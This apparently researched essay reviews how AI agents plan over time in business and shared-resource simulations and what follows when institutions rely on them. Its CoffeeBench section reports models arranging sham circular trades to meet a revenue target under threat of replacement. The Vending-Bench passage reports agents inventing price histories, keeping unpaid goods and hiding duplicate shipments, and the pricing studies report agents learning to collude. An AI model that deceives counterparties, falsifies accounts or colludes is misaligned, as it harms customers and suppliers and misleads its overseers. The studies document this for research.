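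Hoarding cash can look like impatience, because investment costs money now and pays later. Suppose an agent refuses to spend $10,000 on advertising that would bring in $12,000 fifty days later. Impatience alone would explain the refusal only if the agent's discount rate were nearly 280% a year. More likely, the agent did not expect the advertising to bring in that much.

Some direct evidence suggests that foresight matters. Every simulated week, the researchers asked each agent to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all three of which went bankrupt in every run. This comparison covers only five models, and the better forecasters may have been more capable overall.

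The software around a model also made a large difference. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they worked through their developers' own coding tools, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. The results already need updating because the 16 models did not include GPT-6 Astra, which came first or second in two other business simulations later in 2026.

### A finance chief with one action a month

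*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extended the horizon to eleven years. In its simulator, EnterpriseArena, an agent manages the finances of a consumer lender that starts with $15 million. Each month the agent can close the books to get an accurate picture of the company, try to raise money, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened, so an agent had to raise money well before it needed any.

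The paper reports that the simulated company survived all eleven years in only 16% of runs by 11 models, though the per-model survival rates it lists average 19%. Two finance professionals ran the same company, and it survived both times. Their final score averaged $152 million, compared with $79 million for the best model, Qwen3.5-9B. The company survived in 80% of that small model's runs, but in only 20% of those by a much larger model from the same family.

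The professionals closed the books in 94% of months. They tried to raise money only four or five times each, but they built up more than $150 million early on and could survive the downturn. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months. It analyzed the company's position at the start, never updated that analysis, and ran out of cash after 43 months on average. The larger Qwen model made many forecasts but never closed the books, so it kept building on an optimistic plan from the first month.

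Impatience explains little of the models' behavior, because an impatient manager would have eagerly sold shares, which brought in cash within months and added no regular payments. Poor foresight is consistent with the Qwen model's behavior. GPT-5.4's failure looks more like a short planning horizon or inattention, since it had the tools to look ahead and stopped using them. However, two people are a small sample, and Han and colleagues did not test the models that have performed best in more recent simulations.

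### Stock on order and investments not made

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, isolated a more specific error. They had four agents play a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer in the Beer Distribution Game, a supply-chain exercise long used in research with people. Each firm orders from the next one up the chain, waits for delivery, and pays a penalty for holding too much stock or running out.

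Suppose a wholesaler wants 20 crates in total and has 8 in stock and 10 on order. It should order 2 more. If it counts only half of the crates on order, it orders 7, and when everything arrives it has too many. It then cuts its orders sharply, and its supplier sees demand collapse.

The agents, which ran on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, made the error of ignoring goods already on order in every condition, as people do. In chains where all four firms had models of similar reasoning ability, the variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the chain, even though customer demand followed a fixed and known pattern. The researchers call the agents myopic. The error isn't discounting, because an agent gains nothing now by ignoring the goods on order, but it can look like discounting because those goods arrive later.

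Orders fluctuated less when the agents could see one another's stock. In the chain that used GPT-5 throughout, average order variance fell from 31 to 14. This suggests that poor information caused much of the instability, since seeing other firms' stock would not make an agent care more about the future. Without shared information, giving one firm upstream of the retailer a stronger model reduced that firm's costs but raised the chain's total costs. Similarly, a company that upgraded the AI in only one department could reduce that department's costs but raise its overall costs.

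*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) found that agents invested too little in a simulated version of a board game about trade. Players bargain over resources, turn them into other resources, and bid for colonies and technologies that produce more in later turns. The score depends only on final holdings, which are not discounted. The agents' choices looked reasonable turn by turn, but they saved resources when they should have bought productive assets, and they reached the end with little to turn into points.

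Whether an investment is profitable can depend on when the agent makes it. Suppose an asset costs 6 and produces 2 in every later turn of a six-turn game. An agent that buys it in the first turn gets back 10, for a gain of 4, while an agent that buys it in the fourth turn gets back 4, for a loss of 2. An agent that refuses it in the first turn must either discount future income by at least 17% a turn or underestimate what the asset will produce.

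Other mistakes in the same games support the second explanation. GPT-4o-mini traded three units of industry, worth 3, for one ship, worth 1, and judged this a good deal, even though the rules stated each resource's value and the trade involved no delay. Enke and colleagues found that people's calculation errors can also look like time preference. Feng and colleagues based their finding about investment on reading game records and did not count how often the behavior occurred. Several of the models they tested were old by mid-2026.

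Newer models showed some of the same weaknesses in *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), which put them in charge of an online wholesale business with $80,000. Across 15 models with ten runs each, 51% of runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging $188,000, while the best expert-designed strategy reached $436,000.

The weaker models failed in opposite ways. Qwen 3.7 Max, which had also survived every CEO-Bench run while losing most of its cash, used only 22% of its starting capital. MiniMax M3 spent more, but on stock that hardly sold. Impatience might explain why Qwen left so much capital unused, but it is a poor explanation for MiniMax's choice of stock.

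Discounting fits one other failure better. Agents had to apply for approval before selling in some markets and then wait for it. MiniMax M2.5 traded without approval so often that its fines averaged nearly $52,000, about two thirds of its starting capital. An impatient manager might do that. But in one run the same model sold 98 of 142 orders for less than they cost to deliver, which no discount rate can explain.

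### A revenue target and sham trades

The target has the clearest effect in *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulation by the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an AI agent, trade coffee for 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster and tries to maximise its profit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 normally runs the other firms.

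Recent models did fairly well. Sonnet 5.5 earned an average profit of $15,900 and GPT-6 Astra $14,400, compared with $3,200 for a rule-based roaster. Three other models also earned more than the rule-based roaster, and three did not. Sonnet 5.5 earned about half of the researchers' optimistic estimate of the possible profit. Part of its lead came from bargaining down the farmers' prices, which took profit from other firms more than it created any. None of the tested models traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message.

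In 30-day runs, the researchers then told both roasters that their board wanted $20,000 of revenue, more than any model had reached in that time without a target. A roaster that missed the target would lose its role. The researchers told the agents that only revenue counted and left the method up to them.

On the first day, GPT-6 Astra found a way to meet the target. It proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, more than 30 times what consumers would pay. Each firm would book $30,000 of revenue and end up with as much coffee as before. Payment would be due after 90 days, long after the 30-day evaluation window closed.

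Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused, saying it did not want to take part "whatever the target". Other rivals mostly agreed to take part. A second experiment used a profit target of $8,000 instead of the revenue target. The table shows how many of three runs included a circular trade at an inflated price. GPT-6 Astra ran the first roaster in every run.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, stock valued at purchase price | Profit target, stock revalued at the end |
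|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The profit scheme worked because a sale counts as profit on delivery, while goods a firm has bought stay on its books at their purchase price until it uses or sells them. In one run, two copies of GPT-6 Astra sold each other a single kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost, and each booked almost $12,000 of profit. One then turned down real orders from both retailers, because roasting would have used up the expensive kilogram and turned its purchase price into an expense. When the researchers revalued stock at market prices at the end of the run, the scheme stopped being profitable and became rare.

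The target and the threat of replacement are much more likely causes of these trades than a general lack of patience, because GPT-6 Astra made good profits over 90 days without such trades when it had no target. Poor foresight can't explain them, because the model worked out the later consequences accurately. When it proposed the profit scheme, it pointed out that there would be "no payment due in this cycle". The likely influence of this pressure supports the view that institutions set the time horizon of the AI they use. But Sonnet 5.5 refused under the same pressure, so the model mattered too.

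The rates are rough because each condition had only three runs, and few real boards would tell a manager that profit and costs are irrelevant. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning of an audit or a ban on fraud, was enough to stop the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target by legal means, such as selling coffee below cost. This still sacrificed profit for revenue, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work would predict.

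### Vending machines and a real shop

In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) had models operate a simulated vending machine over very long runs, stocking it, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in what Petersson calls "meltdown" loops. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up. The agents seem to have lost track of their plans, and there is little sign that they preferred to have money sooner.

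Petersson's company, Andon Labs, later made the task harder by adding dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. An agent starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can in one simulated year. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a newer entry, reached $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor, Opus 5, which made $11,182.

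The leading model turned $500 into $15,515, a much better result than that of agents that forgot their orders. But according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the company estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times as much. Developers have released stronger models since September, so the gap may already be smaller.

Some of the profit came from cheating. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that earlier models agreed on a minimum price in a competitive version of the simulation. Whether cheating a supplier is short-sighted depends on how the supplier responds. A real supplier would probably demand payment in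 advance or stop delivering. In Vending-Bench, another language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that it can reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

Andon Labs has also had agents run real shops. It worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, which put Claude in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic. In a related trial at a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and was ruined by orders that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

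A larger experiment began in April 2026, when a Claude-based agent named Luna opened a shop in San Francisco with a budget of $100,000. By September the shop had made sales but no profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Rent alone is $7,500 a month, and a new shop run by a person might well lose money in its first months too.

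One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna did nothing. According to the logs, Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. When staff at Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies and reconsider the worker, it recommended dismissal. Forgetting may therefore explain the delay better than present bias, which can lead people to avoid an awkward conversation now even if the problem gets worse later. However, the prompt may also have hinted at the answer. In July, after the dismissal, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue", so the reminder about one worker did not lead it to deal with lateness consistently.

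### What the scores leave out

Most of these simulations can't show whether an agent cares about what happens after the simulation ends. CEO-Bench, for example, scores only the cash an agent finishes with, although anyone buying the company would also pay for its remaining customers. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million. Fable 5 kept a modest customer base into the final week and finished with $12.6 million.

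A fixed end date gives agents the same reason to run down a company as to skip maintenance in a simulated city. Suppose that on day 480 an agent could spend $50,000 on advertising that would bring in $5,000 a month for two years. The campaign would earn $120,000, but only about $3,300 before the run ends on day 500. Both a perfectly patient agent that wanted a high score and a very impatient one would refuse. Fable 5 seems to have planned this way. In its forecast for the last five weeks of its best run, operating spending fell from $35,000 a week to $7,000.

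Researchers could test whether an agent runs the company down only because of its score. They could hand the company to a fixed program on day 500 and add the next two years' profit to the agent's score. If the score was the only reason, the agent would stop running the company down.

EnterpriseArena partly does this by scoring agents on the company's final cash plus five times its last year's revenue. Its agents can do little to exploit the formula because they only raise money and close the books. An agent that also set prices and bought advertising could spend $3 to gain $1 of revenue in the final year and still raise its score by $3. A human manager would have the same incentive if the company were going to be sold at a price set by this formula.

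Most of these tests also use imaginary money, and even the longest simulation covers only eleven years, about a fifth of the time before an unsealed bridge deck would need its $1 million repair.

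## How AI agents manage shared resources and compete repeatedly

An agent that manages a simulated company alone bears all the losses from running it down. When several agents fish the same lake or sell in the same market, each one's best plan also depends on what it expects the others to do. Patience can protect a fishery, because people who care about next year's catch have a reason to leave fish in the water. It can also hold a cartel together, because sellers who care about next year's profit have a reason not to undercut one another.

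### When a fish stock is worth keeping

Even someone who owns a whole fishery may gain by destroying it. Clark (1973) worked out when this happens in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*. Suppose an owner could catch and sell every fish today for $100, or take a sustainable catch that brings in $5 every year. The present value of a yearly payment that never ends is the payment divided by the discount rate. At 3%, the sustainable catch is worth $5/0.03, or about $167, so the owner keeps the fish. At 10%, it is worth only $50, so the owner sells them all.

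The break-even rate is 5%, which is what the stock earns by reproducing. Even a patient owner may sell, because $100 invested elsewhere at 10% earns twice as much as $100 worth of fish. Slow-breeding animals such as blue whales are most at risk. But the last few animals are often expensive to find, so hunting even a slow-growing species to extinction can be unprofitable. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979) found that when the benefit isn't proportional to the catch, a high interest rate justifies extinction only if the stock is small to begin with.

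### When cooperation pays

When agents share a fishery, patience isn't enough to preserve it, because a rival may take the fish that one agent leaves. Repeated contact can solve this problem. Suppose two shops set prices every week. Each earns 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 5, and the rival earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because in any single week a shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one.

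Now suppose each shop will charge the low price forever once the other undercuts it. Keeping the high price is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor per week. Undercutting brings 5 once and 1 a week afterwards. Cooperation pays if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here T is the profit from undercutting, R the profit from cooperating and P the profit once retaliation begins. The threshold in this example is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and undercutting is worth 9. At 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and undercutting is worth 5.25.

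The speed of retaliation can matter more than the yearly discount rate. A shop that discounts at 10% a year has a weekly factor of about 0.998, far above the threshold. If its rival could respond only once every ten years, the factor per round would be 0.39, and the same shop would undercut. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two very patient shops can stay stuck at the low price, since neither gains by raising its price alone.

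Retaliation also requires someone to notice the undercutting. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a version of the condition for a rival that detects it with probability ρ:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + ρ(R − P))

If the rival catches one case in four, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Sharing a lake

Recent models still often exhaust what they share. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them on a version of GovSim, a simulation first published in 2024. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next round, up to that limit, so together they can catch 50 tons a round indefinitely. In Rehm's version, each agent also needs 7 tons a round to survive. In 72.5% of runs, the lake lasted all 12 rounds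 with at least one agent still alive. When the lake's capacity gradually fell to 65 tons, this happened in only 20% of runs.

| Model (five runs per lake) | Lasted 12 rounds, normal lake | Agents left, normal lake | Lasted 12 rounds, shrinking lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 5.0 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 4.6 | 60% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.6 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 3.0 | 0% |
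| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Impatience is a poor explanation for the collapses. Suppose every agent takes its fair share of 10 tons a round. One agent could instead take 60 tons and leave the lake empty, so T is 60, R is 10 and P is 0, and the threshold discount factor is 0.83. A round in the original GovSim is a month, so an agent that trusted the others would need a discount rate of nearly 800% a year to prefer the 60 tons. The highest overall rate in EconEvals was 11.4%. An agent would have a better reason to overfish if it distrusted the others and expected them to overfish.

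Experiments with simple learning programs confirm that moderate patience is enough for agents to share a resource fairly if they act together. In *Kant-Q* (2026), programs trained with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 each caught exactly their fair share of 120 tons in 12 months. The training method had all the agents choose the same action, so none could learn to exploit the others' restraint.

Some of the language models' failures had nothing to do with greed. Mistral Large 3 never overfished the normal lake, but most of its agents starved. GPT-5.4 Mini managed the normal lake perfectly by catching 35 tons a round, exactly what five agents need. That catch is unsustainable in a lake that has shrunk to 65 tons. The fish left after each catch double, so the stock falls from 65 tons to 60, then 50, then 30, which is too little to feed everyone. In the shrinking lake, all five of GPT-5.4 Mini's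 runs ended after eight rounds. Its success in the normal lake may therefore have come from following a cautious rule rather than from looking ahead.

Rehm also let agents write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the normal lake, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Laws helped little when fish were scarce. Agents often proposed expelling members so that the rest could survive, but nearly always voted against it. When Rehm put one such law to the models repeatedly, 8% of votes favoured it if the ballot named someone for immediate removal, and 55% if the removal would come later. This gap may reflect present bias, but the ballot for later removal also didn't show who would go, which may have mattered more than the delay.

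### Draining a shared battery

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how much weight agents give the future. Four copies of a model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds, each with a day and a night. Each agent had to keep its own electricity running until the simulation ended, without knowing when that would be. Agents could store power, contribute some to the reserve or cut their own use, but couldn't communicate. The reserve refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty.

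GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill by up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round and the agents needed 11. When it could refill by at most 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to use backup power, at least 93% of it in the second half of the simulation, so the agents mostly harmed their own later supply.

The researchers also calculated what purely self-interested players would do in the same system. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, such players preserved the reserve even when power was scarce, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why the models depleted it. At 0.90 the players drained it, and the models' results resembled those of players with factors between about 0.90 and 0.92.

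Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that these figures don't estimate the models' own discount factors, and a comparison with EconEvals supports them. With a daily factor of 0.90 to 0.92, a benefit 30 days away keeps only 4% to 8% of its value. In EconEvals, even Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with a rate of 24.8% at the one-month delay, valued money a month away at about 98% of money now. The models were different, but the gap is so large that the agents probably only behaved as if they discounted this steeply. They may instead have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate.

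More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall below the reserve's best refilling level from 46% to 10%, which suggests that poor planning had caused much of the problem. It did not help GPT or Grok. The study also exposes a weakness in the case for short-sighted AI. Training such as MONA may stop a single agent from scheming over many steps, but several short-sighted agents can still ruin a resource they all depend on.

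### What "what if everybody does that?" changed

The original GovSim results were much worse. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had groups of agents fish a lake, graze sheep on a common pasture and run factories that polluted a river. The three settings used the same mathematics. GPT-4o did best, but its groups kept the resource going for all 12 months in only 53% of runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did, and several exhausted the resource in the first month.

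The researchers then tried universalization, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory, and groups lasted about four months longer on average. The sentence included the largest catch the lake could sustain and said that the stock would shrink if everyone took more, so the agents didn't have to work this out themselves. The improvement therefore isn't good evidence that moral reasoning made them care more about the future.

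Other results also suggest that poor arithmetic contributes to overuse. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch kept their resource going much longer. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch with no group involved, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time, so distrust of other agents can't fully explain the overuse. But groups also overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't communicate.

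Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. Large models preserved the lake with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones needed it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to fish sustainably, so a group's restraint doesn't prove that each member could have planned it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes other work from 2025 in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences outperformed short-sighted ones. Prompting agents to consider the future could improve their forecasts, their concern for the future or both.

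### Learning to keep prices high

In a market, the same restraint harms customers. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs could learn this restraint by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, in which an agent tries different actions and updates its estimate of the long-run reward from each. Without communicating, they learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would. If one cut its price, the other responded by lowering its own, then gradually raised it back to the old level.

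The discount factor is an explicit setting in these pricing programs. Keppo and colleagues note that Calvano's team found less collusion when all the programs had a lower discount factor. A developer who chose a high one to make a program plan well would also make it better at colluding. However, such programs need long training before they can collude, which limits their use in real markets.

Language models don't need such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in nearly the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit and could see past prices and its own sales and profits. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist controlling both firms would have charged $1.92.

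Small differences in prompt wording changed the prices agents set. One prompt repeatedly stressed the importance of profit and instructed the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". Another encouraged risky experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The second prompt led to an average price of $1.69, while the first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first prompt also said that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt's sentence about lower prices drew attention to something agents already knew.

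Many of the plans the agents wrote for themselves expressed concern about starting a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. This is good evidence that concern about retaliation helped keep prices high, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

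A prompt about discounting had almost no effect on prices. The researchers replaced the undercutting prompt's emphasis on the long run with a statement that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price was still $1.69, and the plans mentioned price wars more often. The researchers speculate that the sentence drew attention to the future by dismissing it. A simpler explanation is that the instruction didn't say how much to discount later profit. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers profit sooner but is patient enough to collude.

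In February 2026, the team tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with the profit prompt, and it still priced above the competitive level. The median price was $1.72, a little over halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

### Putting a number on patience

Keppo and colleagues told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents to use a factor of zero. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and had to learn about demand from their own sales, like those in the earlier study.

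| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The first and third rows fit the condition for cooperation. The mixed pair fits less well, because a seller with a discount factor of zero should ignore any threat of retaliation. In one typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the myopic one about $1.60. Under the market's demand formula, the myopic agent would have earned the most that round by charging about $1.55. It may have been following its rival's price instead of calculating its own best price.

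Hiding one seller's past prices from the other weakened collusion without making either agent less patient, as the formula for imperfect detection predicts. Adding sellers eventually weakened it too, though three patient agents charged more than two did. Two models of different sizes colluded almost as well as two of the same size, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Tests with GPT-5-mini supported the main findings and showed that agents also respond to an explicit instruction not to collude.

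### When agents don't know how long the game lasts

A known end date undermines cooperation. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a seller has no reason to cooperate in it. If both sellers expect this, the threat of retaliation also stops deterring them in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied how agents built on Gemini Pro respond to the length of a game. When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they settled on the competitive outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its choice alone. When the prompt gave a number of rounds and asked for the highest total profit, they recognised that the game would repeat and changed their choices slowly. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, the agents had no steady planning horizon of their own. They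 wavered between short-sighted and long-run play, and how they did so depended heavily on the model.

In one of the games, two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns its output multiplied by 15 minus their combined output. Competing firms produce 5 each and earn 25. If both cut output to 3.75, each earns 28.1, while a firm that cheats by producing 5.625 earns 31.6 for one round. The condition for cooperation gives

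δ ≥ (31.6 − 28.1) / (31.6 − 25) = 0.53

Both agents started with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4, the other followed, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one firm cheat, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the cheating stopped. As a known final round approached, one agent produced 4.5 and then, in the last round, 5.25, which was its most profitable reply. An agent with a constant discount factor would not become more impatient in round nine, so this late increase is better evidence of strategic skill than of time preference.

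When the agents could see only the group's total output, they behaved erratically and stopped cooperating, even though a firm can work out its best response from that total. In another game, the prompt explained how to cooperate and told the agents to punish cheats, so they succeeded partly by following instructions.

### Concern for the future, skill and wording

The pricing results with a stated discount factor are the best evidence here that a model can weigh future payoffs in its decisions, but the prompt told it how much weight to give them. The battery experiment left that weight up to the models, but its results are easier to explain by poor planning than by discounting. Neither shows how much weight a model gives the future when the prompt doesn't specify it. Abels and colleagues found that models valued the environment less in a shared-resource game than on choice tests, which is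 another reason not to infer this weight from a questionnaire.

Strategic skill explains more of the evidence than concern for the future does. Models kept lakes from being overfished more often when they could calculate a sustainable catch, and they colluded by anticipating a rival's response. More skilled models should therefore manage shared resources better, even if they care no more about the future, but they could also be better at keeping prices high. Rehm and Bracale Syrnikov's team did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may already do better.

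The wording of a prompt can matter more than both of these factors. Some prompts changed prices, and Rehm found that a single sentence of framing could change how often agents voted to remove themselves, from 2.5% to 91% of the time. A model's behavior under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a lasting disposition.

Researchers could separate discounting from poor foresight by running the same model in a simulated fishery and a simulated market. They would state a discount factor in only some runs, and in some they would also supply the sustainable catch or the most profitable price. If the model overfished without these figures but preserved the stock with them, poor foresight was the cause. The model's partners would also have to be patient, because otherwise it might overfish out of distrust.

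A city might want a patient AI to manage its reservoir while its contractors use equally patient AI systems to bid for bridge repairs. To discourage the bidders from colluding, the city could attract more of them and keep the losing bids secret, which would make it harder for colluding bidders to detect and punish undercutting. Choosing a less patient system for the reservoir would not prevent the collusion.

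## How replacing human decision-makers would change firms and governments

How much harm a short-sighted AI manager does depends on the institution around it. A city with regular inspections and engineers who persistently object to bad decisions may lose very little if its AI manager slightly undervalues repairs with distant benefits. The same fault could be expensive in a city that has let its engineers go, bought the same system as its neighbours, and won't discover the corrosion for twenty years.

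### What staff do besides their jobs

Human staff stop some bad plans in ways that no job description mentions. An inspector phones the chief engineer after repeatedly finding rust, or an accountant asks why nobody has spent the maintenance budget. Others work slowly, talk to a newspaper or resign. If ten inspectors each have a 20% chance of speaking up about a neglected bridge, and they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If the inspectors are instead ten copies of an AI model that all react in the same way, that chance is only 20%.

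These brakes are imperfect. The survey of financial executives suggested that people's norms restrain fraud much more than they restrain neglect of the future. An AI system can also have its own brakes, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it refused to join the sham coffee trades. But a city that relies on an AI system's brakes depends on whatever its supplier's training happened to produce.

Staff also have knowledge that takes years to replace. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how managers might lose it without noticing. AI produces plausible work, so managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work and stop hiring. As experienced people leave and nobody learns from them, the organization gradually loses their knowledge.

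When an institution uses AI and stops hiring trainees, the resulting shortage of senior staff can take years to appear. Suppose a city's bridge department has 20 senior engineers. Two retire each year, and two trainees who joined eight years earlier replace them. The city buys an AI system and hires no trainees for five years. It saves money immediately and still has 20 senior engineers in year eight, because trainees hired before the freeze keep qualifying. The number then falls by two a year, reaching ten in year 13. The shortage begins three years after the city resumes hiring, and a manager judged on three years of spending would see only the savings.

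Rohde's paper bases its argument on other people's research and has no new data. It cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved a lot since, so the 19% is a poor guide to current tools. The mistaken belief is more relevant, because managers who freeze hiring often rely on similar impressions. If the AI can do everything the senior engineers did, the city loses little, but it needs someone who can judge whether the AI can.

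### When many institutions use the same model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two competing firms that hire from one pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. Each can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together can end up with worse hires than if both had kept their evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same flawed list instead of getting a fresh opinion on the remaining applicants.

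For public works, the bigger worry is that many cities could make the same mistake at once. Suppose 50 cities each decide whether to seal a bridge deck, and sealing is right for all of them. Human managers wrongly defer 10% of the time, independently of one another. A shared AI model wrongly defers 6% of the time, but makes the same choice in every city. Switching to the model lowers the average number of unsealed decks from five to three, but raises the chance of at least 20 unsealed decks from less than one in a million to 6%. If the region's contractors can rebuild five decks a year, rebuilding 50 failed decks would take ten years.

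Real cities would behave less uniformly, because their bridges differ and they give their systems different instructions. The risk of uniform decisions is greatest where cities don't specify an interest rate. The leading models' implied rates are close together, and slightly raising one model's default could reverse the decision on every borderline repair in every city that relies on it.

### Faster decisions and slow feedback

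If a neglected bridge deck takes eight years to show damage, an official who defers 50 repairs a year will have deferred 400 before the first damage appears, while an AI system that defers 5,000 a year will have deferred 40,000. AI can shorten the wait a little by reading every inspection report, but salt still takes years to corrode the steel.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of this problem in government, although it used a simple formula, not a trained AI model. From 2016, the government looked for overpaid welfare recipients by taking each person's yearly income from tax records and spreading it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and lawfully claimed benefits, appeared to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year and to owe money back. Officers had previously looked into such cases themselves, and automation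 raised the number from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

Some staff objected, but the government kept using the averaging method until late 2019. In 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission found the scheme unfair and illegal. Ministers had counted the expected savings at the start, while the refunds and the harm to recipients came years later. The scheme's time horizon came from its budget targets, because a formula has no preferences.

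AI models capable of planning over decades are only a few years old, so nobody has yet observed how a flood barrier or a pension fund fares after thirty years of their decisions.

### Effects on the people who remain

AI might also change the time preferences of the people who work with it. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient*, reports on experiments by Yuanyuan Li and colleagues in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*. Participants imagined booking a holiday and waited 20 seconds for advice from either a human specialist or a chatbot. During the wait, they chose between $30 immediately and $35 in four weeks. Those waiting for the chatbot chose the $30 significantly more often, and said that four weeks felt further away.

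The researchers think this happens because people associate computers with speed, which makes their sense of time run faster while they wait. The effect disappeared when they told participants the chatbot was deliberately taking its time. It also disappeared when the advice came instantly, or when the offer named a calendar date instead of "one month".

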